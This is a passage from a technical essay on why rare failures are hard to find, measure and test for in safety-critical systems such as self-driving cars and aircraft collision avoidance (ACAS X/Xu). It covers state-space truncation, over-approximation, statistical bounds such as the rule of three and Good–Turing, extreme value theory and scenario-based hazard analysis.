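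Munsky and Khammash had introduced the same accounting in 2006 with finite state projection, a method for chemical reactions in cells. The state is the number of molecules of each substance, and one equation per state describes how its probability changes over time. There may be infinitely many states. The method keeps n of them, solves their equations and adds up the probabilities pₙ(t, x) that remain at time t. The shortfall,

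εₙ(t) = 1 − Σ pₙ(t, x)

is the probability that has leaked out, and it measures the error in the result. If the shortfall exceeds a tolerance, the program adds states and tries again. *Adaptive Finite State Projection with Quantile-Based Pruning* (2025) also removes unlikely states as the calculation proceeds, with a bound on the error this causes.

The method often needs more states than a computer can handle, as *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (2016) points out. *A finite state projection algorithm for the stationary solution* (Gupta, Mikelson and Khammash, 2017) gives the example of ten proteins with up to 1,000 copies each, which together have about 10³⁰ possible states.

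The upper bound on the failure probability becomes too loose to be useful over long periods, because probability can enter the absorbing state but never leave it, and eventually all of it ends up there. Suppose the model of a system that runs without restarting leaks one millionth of its remaining probability into that state each hour. After a million hours, about 63% of the probability has leaked, and the upper bound is at least 0.63 even if the system has never come close to failing.

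One way to stop the leak is to delete every transition that leaves the explored part of the model, as engineers do when they simply drop the unlikely states. Gupta and colleagues report that this has given accurate long-run results in some examples, but that no theory guarantees this in general. Their method instead sends the leaking probability back to a chosen state inside the model, and they prove that the error shrinks as the model grows. The proof requires that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover models that include a fatal crash, from which no transition leads back to ordinary driving.

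### Keeping every behaviour

Another approach is to shrink the model without removing any behaviour. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) uses an interval abstraction, which divides the state space into boxes. The small model allows a move from box A to box B if at least one detailed state in A can move to a state in B. Every move in the detailed system therefore has a counterpart in the small model, which is called an over-approximation for this reason. If no path through the boxes reaches an unsafe box, the detailed system is safe.

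If going is unsafe in one state of a group and safe in the other 9,999, the small model treats going as possibly unsafe in the whole group, rather than averaging over the states. This can cause false alarms, because the small model also contains runs that the real system could never make.

Suppose a car is 45 to 50 metres behind a van and closing at 1 metre per second, and the model divides distance into boxes of 5 metres. After a second, a car that started at 45.5 metres is at 44.5, so the model must allow a move to the 40–45 box. The model records only which box the car is in, not that a car which has just entered a box needs five seconds to cross it, so it must allow a move to the 35–40 box a second later. It therefore includes a possible collision after ten seconds, although the real car would need at least 45.

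Engineers deal with this by refinement. They replay the reported failure in the detailed system. If the car still collides, they have found a fault. If it doesn't, they divide the boxes along that path into smaller ones and check again. With 1-metre boxes, the false collision at ten seconds disappears, but the model has five times as many distance steps. Dividing five variables this way would multiply the number of boxes by 3,125, so it is better to split only the boxes that cause false alarms.

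### ACAS X and the intruder that flew straight

Both approaches have been tested at length on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its predecessor, TCAS, prevented several mid-air collisions, but two airliners collided over Überlingen in 2002 even though both had received TCAS instructions.

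ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores. Its designers built the table by solving a Markov decision process on a grid of positions and speeds, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. The system interpolates between grid points. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) report 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which lead to at least half a trillion cases, too many to verify directly.

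Earlier work avoided this problem by using safe regions. The researchers analysed the flight paths rather than the table. For each piece of advice, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can't have a near collision. They proved each formula for all values of its parameters, such as the pilot's minimum acceleration. Anyone can then test a piece of advice by checking whether the aircraft is inside the corresponding region. The proofs don't depend on the table's contents, so they still hold if the table changes.

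But that proof assumed an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, so the theorem did not apply to a flight in which the intruder turned or climbed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer removed part of this exclusion by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder chooses its own acceleration and the pilot needs a strategy that works whatever the intruder does. The intruder need not be hostile, since two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can still pick manoeuvres that conflict.

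The pilot can't see the intruder's acceleration and can only assume a limit c on it, so the winning strategy adds c as a margin. If the advice is to climb with an acceleration of at least a, the pilot accelerates upwards at a + c until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. Even if the intruder also accelerates upwards at c, the relative acceleration is still a. The problem is then equivalent to one with a steady intruder, so the safe region for that case still applies. ACAS X assumes that a is a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. If the intruder can accelerate at an eighth of g, the pilot's aircraft must be capable of three eighths of g.

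The proof therefore has to assume that the intruder is less manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because an aircraft can't be certain of escaping a more agile one. Other limits may be temporary. The intruder can turn horizontally in only one of the simpler models, where the pilot follows a single piece of advice, and the paper leaves combining these turns with later advice to future work. The theorem also covers only advice that passes the safe-region test, so someone still has to check which entries in the table pass.

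Within these limits, a one-in-a-billion sequence of accelerations gets the same protection as a common one. Neither a truncated model nor stress testing in simulation can offer this.

### Bounding the probability of a near collision

A worst-case proof fails if even one possible sequence of events ends badly, however unlikely that sequence is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines over-approximation with probabilities. The neural networks it examines were trained to imitate a simplified version of the ACAS X table, because a network needs about a thousandth of the memory.

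The method divides the possible encounters into cells. For each cell, a verification program finds every piece of advice the network could give anywhere in that cell. The calculation then uses the worst of this advice and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could reach. The resulting risk estimate can be too high but never too low for the assumed dynamics.

In a reduced version of the problem, with an intruder that descends at 90 feet per second, an initial 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1.0 on the probability of a near collision. This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible next cells differed a lot in risk, which lowered the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells. Adding a second splitting rule lowered it to 0.0268 with 12 million cells. Using cells that small everywhere would have required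 236 million.

For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days of computing. It applies to the worst starting position 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, not to an average over flights. Some of the assumptions are also pessimistic. For instance, after an instruction to climb or descend, the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. But the intruder has only three possible accelerations, each with a probability of one third. Stronger manoeuvres have probability zero in the model, so the bound doesn't account for them.

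### Collisions in an early version of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the variant of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can tell an aircraft to turn left or right. An early prototype replaced its lookup tables with 45 neural networks, which became a standard test for verification programs. Most of that work checked single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether a series of decisions avoids a collision.

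The analysis favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. It rounded each encounter to a grid before the network received it, so the network had a finite number of possible inputs. The program then worked backwards from about 1.27 million sets of near-collision states. It calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept the positions in which the network would have given the command that led to the later state, and repeated this until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart.

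The search usually found a failure in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks and without rounding, the near collisions still happened. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. Designers often judge such systems by how many near collisions they prevent on average, but a system can do well on this measure while causing others.

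Random simulation seldom finds these cases. For encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in altitude, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations and found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch, or about one in 21 million runs. In those near collisions, the aircraft the system was steering never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second. They drew the starting conditions uniformly, so these figures measure how hard the failures are to find, not how often they would occur in service.

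Bak and Tran also proved safety, but only for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and only for the version that rounds its inputs. The original networks could still give different advice between grid points. An operator could make the proof apply to a real aircraft by adding the rounding to its software, though this would make control slightly worse.

### Checking the tables themselves

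In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables they copy. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables advised doing nothing, but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables commanded a turn. Doing nothing is the right answer in large, uniform parts of the table, so a network can reach a high average accuracy without getting the turns right.

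Boniol and colleagues avoid the copying error by storing the tables as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram leads to the advice through a series of yes-or-no questions and stores identical parts only once. Each table has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 megabytes. Its diagram takes up less than 3 megabytes and gives the same advice in every state. A program can check whether a property holds for the whole table by searching the diagram for an exception.

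They checked ten properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks. Four of the ten are violated by actual entries in at least one of the five tables. The earlier proofs may still be correct, since they covered only a few networks and the violations may be in parts of the tables that those networks do not copy. But an engineer can't assume that a property proved for a network also holds for the table, or that a property that holds for one table holds for the others. It is also unclear whether the tables or the properties are wrong, because the tables are the reference for how ACAS Xu behaves, while the properties express what people expected of it.

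The diagrams include every state in the tables, however rare, but leave out the scores behind each piece of advice. The system needs those scores to combine its advice when there are several intruders, so for now the diagrams work only with one intruder.

### Nothing cut, and still nothing there

All of these methods start from a model that someone has written. STAMINA finds new states by following the model's transitions, and no transition in the 4,800-state freeway model leads to a lane closure. Even if STAMINA cut no states, its lower and upper bounds on the chance of driving into a closed lane would both be 0.

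Over-approximation has the same gap. The method of Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues covers every possible movement within a box, but it takes the perception system's errors from simulations. If the simulated camera never mistakes cones for litter, the model gives that error a probability of zero unless someone adds it. Their proof that the safety estimates err on the cautious side therefore requires that the model does too, and that the system's estimate of its own state is well calibrated.

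Intervals can help when only a number is uncertain. An engineer who doesn't know how often crews close a lane could let the rate vary between zero and one in 100,000 trips and calculate the worst case. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for models of living cells, where they call having the correct model "a very strong assumption". They want it to cover unknown reactants as well as unknown rates, but report that existing programs offer very limited support. In the freeway example, the engineer would still have to think of lane closures before giving them a range of rates.

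The collision avoidance proofs include only one intruder aircraft in the state. If a pilot climbs to avoid it and meets a third aircraft, the theorem still holds for the first two but does not bound the probability of hitting the third.

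## Estimating how much risk lies in events the data do not contain

When an event is missing from a model because it never appeared in the driving logs, there is no removed probability for a program to add up. Statisticians can still estimate how much the logs missed, but only under assumptions that don't always hold in real driving.

### Why counting gives zero

Engineers usually estimate the probabilities in a model by counting. If a log has n observations and event i occurs nᵢ times, the estimate is nᵢ/n. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other set of probabilities makes the observed log more likely.

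The likelihood of the log is p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …, where pᵢ is the probability of event i, nᵢ is the number of times it occurred, and the probabilities add up to 1. An event that never occurred contributes a factor of p⁰ = 1, whatever its probability. Giving it a positive probability leaves less for the events that did occur, which lowers the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood fit therefore gives the missing event a probability of exactly zero.

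An engineer can avoid a zero estimate by adding one to every count. With 100,000 trips and no lane closures, the estimate becomes about 1 in 100,000, ten times the true rate of one in a million. This is more useful to a planner than zero, but it depends only on the added one and the length of the log, so every event missing from the log gets the same estimate. The method also works only for events the engineer has already listed.

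### The rule of three

If an event has probability p per trip, the chance of n trips without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and it is smaller for any higher p. The rule of three therefore gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n trials.

If a log of 100,000 trips contains no lane closures, the upper bound on the closure rate is 3 in 100,000, thirty times the true rate. The log is therefore compatible with closures being far more common than they are, or never happening at all.

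Safety engineers apply the same rule to accidents. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, considers a requirement that a car have less than one accident per million hours. Three million hours without an accident would show this with 95% confidence. One accident during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n, where n is the number of hours tested, so the test then needs about 4.74 million hours.

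The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that p is the same in each, and that future trips will be like the recorded ones. A hundred thousand summer trips put no bound on crashes caused by ice. A software update can change p, so strictly the count starts again with each release. Åsljung gives this as a reason test driving scales badly.

Someone also has to notice an event before it can be counted. If a car's state has no variable for lane closures, a log without closures is not evidence that none occurred. Crashes are easier to count because people record them whatever the cause, so a bound on all crashes includes those from causes nobody thought of.

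### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), still called road testing on this scale impractical.

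Commercial robotaxis have since driven that many miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

Those miles included serious crashes, so they don't meet Kalra and Paddock's condition, but they allow a direct comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes against 58. With three events, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.75 divided by the distance, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for the human benchmark. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the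 difference. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

El Español reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. According to Clubic, Waymo calculates the human figure itself and applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would still be about four times Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that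 of human drivers, although the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage.

The same mileage provides less evidence about any particular event that has not happened yet. If a kind of accident never occurred in the 271.3 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) compares Waymo's total with the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If cars like Waymo's drove all 3 trillion, an accident at the upper-bound rate would happen about 33,000 times a year.

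### Types seen only once

The rule of three bounds one event at a time. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, covers all unseen types together:

P(next observation is a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a fleet logs 20,000 road obstructions and sorts them into types such as mattresses, ladders and loose dogs. If 60 types appear only once, the chance that the next obstruction is a new type is about 60/20,000, or 0.3%. If the fleet meets an obstruction every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new type about once every 333,000 miles.

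This works because an observation picked at random from the log can stand in for the next one. Its type is new to the rest of the log only if it was the sole example, and the probability of picking such an observation is N₁/n. A type with probability p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected probability of unseen types and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of N₁/n, and these two amounts are almost equal when p is small.

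The Good–Turing estimate could give a probability for Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", but it does not measure how much harm those events would cause. The unseen 0.3% could consist of minor hazards, such as unusual furniture, or severe ones, such as collapsed bridges.

The estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that stays the same. It also depends on how the observations are sorted into types. If the staff counted every colour of mattress as a separate type, N₁ would go up without any change on the road. Sorting by software can cause the opposite error if, for example, the software labels a coned-off lane as litter, so that the closure adds one to a large count instead of appearing as a type seen once. If no type has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero again.

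### Ten hazards or a hundred thousand

According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the overall totals on crash dashboards can make unusual real-world cases seem less important. Koopman is also associated with an argument about the "heavy tail", a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare but together make up much of the risk.

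Suppose one road has ten types of hazard, each of which a car meets once in a million miles. Another road has 100,000 types, each of which a car meets once in 10 billion miles. On both roads, a car meets some hazard once in 100,000 miles. Now suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles, and engineers permanently fix each type of hazard the first time a car meets it.

| | Ten types | 100,000 types |
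|---|---|---|
| Total rate at the start | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Expected encounters with each type | 10 | 0.001 |
| Types found and fixed | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Share of the risk that remains | 0.005% | 99.9% |

The remaining share of the risk is the chance that the fleet has not met a given type, which is e⁻¹⁰ on the road with ten types and e⁻⁰·⁰⁰¹ on the road with 100,000. Halving the risk on the second road would take 6.9 billion miles, or about 35 years at Waymo's pace in mid-2026. The example is optimistic because it assumes that every fix works and none creates a new hazard.

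Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles on each of two roads, without fixing anything, and logs about 100 hazards on each. One road has ten equally common types of hazard and the other has 100,000. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hazard will be of a new type is the share of logged hazards whose type has appeared only once. On the first road, each type appears about ten times and almost none appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. On the second, nearly all of the 100 hazards are of different types, so the estimate is close to 100%. Real roads are somewhere between the two, and a company could find out roughly where by carefully sorting its incidents by type.

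A fleet that has driven far enough can show that its total crash rate is low, even if the hazards include a heavy tail of rare types. The tail matters when a company wants to lower the rate further, because fixing the hazards it has already met hardly changes the chance of meeting a new one. A response that works for many types at once, such as slowing down for anything the car can't identify, would help more.

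### Why a rare event barely affects training

Training to minimise average error favours common features, such as asphalt texture, over rare ones, such as cones. Liu and Feng describe a further difficulty, the "curse of rarity", in which random variation among the ordinary examples can mask the effect of the rare ones.

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the parameters, and averages the results. The average estimates the gradient, the direction of change that most improves the network. If one frame in a million shows cones, a batch of 1,000 frames has a 99.9% chance of containing none.

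Even in a large batch, random variation among ordinary frames can outweigh the effect of a rare event. Suppose that each ordinary frame pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, and that each frame with cones pushes it up by 1. In a batch of a million frames, one of which has cones, that frame moves the average by 0.000001. The random pushes from the other frames don't cancel exactly, and typically leave an error of about 0.001, a thousand times larger than the effect of the cones. Reducing the error to the size of that effect would take a batch of 10¹² frames with the same proportion of cones.

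Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. Let ρ be the share of rare events in the data, and assume ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Then an estimate that sets every ordinary event's contribution to zero has the same expected value as the full average. If the typical size of a contribution is also the same for rare and ordinary events, the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times as large. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, that is a factor of a million. Liu and Feng say the assumption about sizes holds best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

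Safer cars make the problem worse because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng report that in driving, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual ways of rebalancing data handle ratios below a thousand to one. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, also faced ratios above 10,000 to one when they tried to predict failures of a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot. They trained one model to discard clearly safe states and a second to classify the rest.

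Variance also makes rare events hard to measure. After n independent trips, the relative error of an estimated probability p is about 1/√(np). Getting that error down to 10% requires about 100 occurrences, so an event that happens once in a million trips takes about 100 million trips to measure that precisely.

Dense reinforcement learning, a method for testing cars in simulation, reduces the noise by discarding ordinary data, but someone has to decide which data are ordinary. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crashes alone may not be enough, since a car also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. If engineers keep only the moments when another vehicle was close, they will discard the freeway frames in which the car approached a row of cones with no vehicle in range.

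Liu and Feng also suggest relying less on examples of each event. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and a network that could reason from general knowledge might not need to have seen cones in the right lane before. Liu and Feng mention language models as a possible source of such knowledge, but caution that these models make things up.

### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory uses near misses, which are more common than crashes, to estimate how often crashes happen. Civil engineers developed applications of the theory to estimate, for example, how often the sea will rise above a wall it has never topped, and Åsljung applies the theory to cars.

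The method needs a measure of how close a car came to a collision. Åsljung prefers the brake threat number, which is the braking the car needs to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking it can manage. Suppose a car is 12.5 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second. It needs to brake at 10²/(2 × 12.5) = 4 metres per second squared. If it can manage at most 8 metres per second squared, the threat number is 0.5. When the threat number is 1, braking can only just prevent the collision.

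The engineer picks a threshold u, keeps the peaks above it, and fits a curve known as the generalised Pareto distribution to them. The chance that a peak above u also exceeds some higher value x is

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. Putting x = 1 and multiplying by the frequency of peaks above u gives the estimated frequency of collisions.

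The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threat number exceeds 0.5 once every 1,000 kilometres and σ is 0.05. With ξ = 0.1, the formula predicts a collision once in about a million kilometres. With ξ = 0, where the curve becomes an exponential, it predicts one in 22 million. With ξ = −0.1, the curve ends exactly at 1, and the formula predicts that the car will never crash. Engineers have to estimate ξ from a limited number of peaks, so Åsljung reports confidence intervals along with the estimates.

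The choice of measure also matters. Time to collision, a common alternative, divides the distance by the closing speed. It is 1.25 seconds both for the car behind the van and for a car that approaches a van at 1 metre per second from 1.25 metres away, although the second car needs only a twentieth of the braking available in the example to avoid a collision. Åsljung found that measures based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more credible results.

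To check the method, Åsljung fitted it to 250,000 kilometres of human driving and compared the estimated crash frequency with accident statistics. The estimates were credible but depended on the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves few peaks to fit. When Åsljung used only the most extreme events, the estimates implied that the drivers were much safer than average. This may be true, since they were trained test drivers, but the comparison can't rule out a badly chosen threshold.

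Near misses can also give an early warning. In a simulated field test, a monitor based on this method withdrew unsafe software much sooner than one that waited for crashes.

### The shifted power law

Many simulators model the behavior of other drivers with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In a Gaussian, values more than five standard deviations from the mean have a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that sudden changes in acceleration are far more common than a Gaussian predicts.

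They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with the standard deviation of that prediction. They then divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and fitted this formula to the results:

P(|error| > s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

The constant a is positive and k is negative. With a fixed at 5, k averaged about −0.21 for both human drivers and automated vehicles. The probability of an error above five standard deviations is then about 1 in 27, roughly 60,000 times the probability under a Gaussian. The formula is the generalised Pareto curve with its threshold at zero, so Chen and colleagues in effect fit all the data with a curve that Åsljung uses only for the extremes.

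Some of the gap probably comes from the network. In data from Toyota cars with adaptive cruise control, the fitted curve puts 21% of errors beyond five predicted standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4% of its probability beyond five of its actual standard deviations from the mean, so the network must have underestimated the spread in these data by a factor of at least two. A Gaussian with the correct spread would have done better, though it might still have underestimated the tail.

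Chen and colleagues also ran both distributions in a traffic simulator. With the Gaussian, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas the real rate of about 2 per million would have produced around 70. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not significantly different from the real rate. But the published test statistic implies that this figure is based on only about four crashes, which would be compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million. The simulation shows that the tail strongly affects the crash rate, but it is weak evidence that this power law has the right tail.

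### Hazards that are not on the curve

Extrapolation assumes that the same process produces both the near misses and the crashes. This is reasonable for a car following a van, since a crash is a more severe version of braking late. But a new kind of hazard can come from a different process, and then data on near misses may not help estimate its risk. For example, a town can estimate the height of its worst flood from a century of rainfall records, but those records contain no information about the condition of the dam upstream, which could also cause a flood if it failed.

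The estimates above cover only certain kinds of crash. Åsljung considers only collisions with other vehicles. Chen and colleagues' simulator contains only vehicles, and all its highway crashes were rear-end collisions or cut-ins. Neither estimate includes road workers, regardless of the shape of the tail.

The freeway car may also give no warning before it hits the cones. It calculates the threat number from the objects it has detected, so if it doesn't recognise the cones as an obstacle, the number stays at zero until the collision. Neither a thousand successful stops behind vans nor the curve fitted to them provides evidence of how likely this failure is.

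Suppose the fitted curve predicts one collision in 22 million kilometres, and the car's trips average 22 kilometres. A closure that appears once in a million trips also appears once in 22 million kilometres. If the car drives into it every time, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. More driving behind vans would narrow the confidence interval without moving it towards the true rate. Åsljung accepts that some cases are too rare for statistical methods to detect, and suggests adding tests on a closed track, where engineers can set up the closure themselves.

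## Listing the situations and measuring how many have been tested

Engineers can stage a lane closure on a test track or in a simulator years before their cars encounter one on the road, but only if lane closures are on the list of situations to test. Engineers build that list in stages, starting from a description of where the car will drive. Coverage metrics then measure how much of the list the tests have covered.

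### Where the car may drive

An operational design domain (ODD) for the freeway car might limit it to three-lane freeways, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 35 metres per second. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a similar example and adds that the car needs a way to detect whether it is still inside these limits. Satellite positioning can show which road the car is on, and a camera can measure the light and detect fog. A detector that uses machine learning will also make mistakes.

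Suppose the ODD also excludes roadworks. The car is then outside its ODD as soon as the crew puts out cones, even though its position, the light and the weather haven't changed. The car has to recognise the closure to detect that it is outside its ODD, and a car that could do this reliably would have less need for the exclusion.

If the ODD doesn't mention roadworks, the closure is inside it. The National Academies describe roads as an "open world", in which a car will meet new kinds of objects and vehicles even within its ODD. Companies also differ in how they write these limits. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar considered inconsistently specified ODDs a critical problem. They also wanted a common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a car leaves its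 ODD.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Hazard analysis is the search for ways the system could cause harm. One widely used method is the four-step System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the freeway car, one hazard is entering a part of the road where people are working.

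They then draw the system as a set of controllers, showing the commands each one gives and the information it receives. The planning software commands the brakes, engine and steering, and receives data from the camera and radar. The diagram can also include organisations, such as the road authority that issues closure notices.

Next, they take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For braking, the entries might be:

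| Command to brake | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car holds its speed towards the cones |
| Given when braking is dangerous | The car brakes hard for an empty lane with a truck close behind |
| Given at the wrong time | The car starts to brake 40 metres before the cones at 30 metres per second |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes when a truck briefly hides the cones |

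Finally, the analysts look for causes. The car might fail to brake because its camera is dirty, because the closure notice arrives late, or because its software has no variable to represent a closed lane. STPA doesn't use probabilities, so the analysts can find this missing variable without knowing how often crews close lanes, and they can include rare events in the table as easily as common ones.

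But the analysts still have to think of the situations that make a command unsafe. The freeway car has five actions and there are four kinds of unsafe command, so the analysts have 20 boxes to fill. "Doesn't brake", for example, is unsafe only in some situations. A team that thinks only of slow vans and traffic jams can fill all 20 boxes without mentioning a cone.

### From a sentence to a test case

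To test for a hazard, engineers turn it into scenarios, usually at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for example "the car approaches a roadworks closure in its lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range of values for each. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, and a simulator can run it.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
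|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car (metres per second) | 20–35 | 30 |
| Distance at which the first cone comes into view (metres) | 50–200 | 120 |
| Spacing between cones (metres) | 5–20 | 10 |
| Workers behind the cones | 0–6 | 3 |

Using whole numbers only, this logical scenario contains 16 × 151 × 16 × 7 = 270,592 concrete ones.

The choice of range can remove the dangerous cases. At 35 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 77 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Suppose an engineer raises the lower limit on the viewing distance from 50 to 100 metres because cones are usually visible from much further away. Every remaining case leaves enough room to stop. The test set no longer includes a closure 60 metres beyond the crest of a hill, although the wording of the functional scenario hasn't changed.

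### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A van ahead brakes gently | Low sun hides cones from the camera, as tests have shown |
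| Unknown | A sofa lies on the hard shoulder | A crew closes a lane, and nobody on the team has considered roadworks |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous categories. They can improve the car or narrow its ODD to address known hazards, and they look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, and the Good–Turing estimate gives only the rate at which new types turn up, so developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

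How much risk is acceptable is an open question. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the standard gives no guidance on this and that the experts found it "notoriously ambiguous" for judging machine learning. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case, which supports each safety claim with evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600 as a good example. Its third edition, published in 2023, added driverless trucks.

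The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles includes a minimum set of traffic scenarios. But a minimum set can't show whether a company's own list is complete, and the experts at the 2024 seminar knew of no standard set that could. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) still heard similar complaints when they interviewed nine specialists at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One specialist described certification scenarios as a minimum level of performance and human driving statistics as a higher standard.

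### How a lane closure drops off the list

A team can leave out a condition at any of these stages without deciding to. Suppose the team's ODD template has rows for road type, weather, light and traffic, but none for temporary changes to the road. The hazard analysts work from the template and the scenario writers work from the hazard analysis, so none of the final scenarios includes roadworks. A reviewer who checks the team's written assumptions won't find this one, because nobody wrote "no roadworks".

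A team that thinks of closures can still drop them later. Risk assessment follows hazard analysis, and the National Academies describe it as a way to set priorities by weighing how likely and serious each hazard is. If time is short, a one-in-a-million closure can stay at the bottom of the ranking through every release.

The omission can also affect training. The National Academies see promise in "scenario-driven development", in which designers divide the ODD into a catalogue of scenarios and decide how much training data each learned component needs for each one. They can then require higher accuracy where errors would do more harm, so that training doesn't lower accuracy in rare scenarios to raise it in common ones. But designers can't set a target for a scenario missing from the catalogue, so the closure would get no training data or tests.

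### Coverage of the ODD and of scenarios

A coverage figure is usually the number of listed situations that the tests have exercised, divided by the total number on the list.

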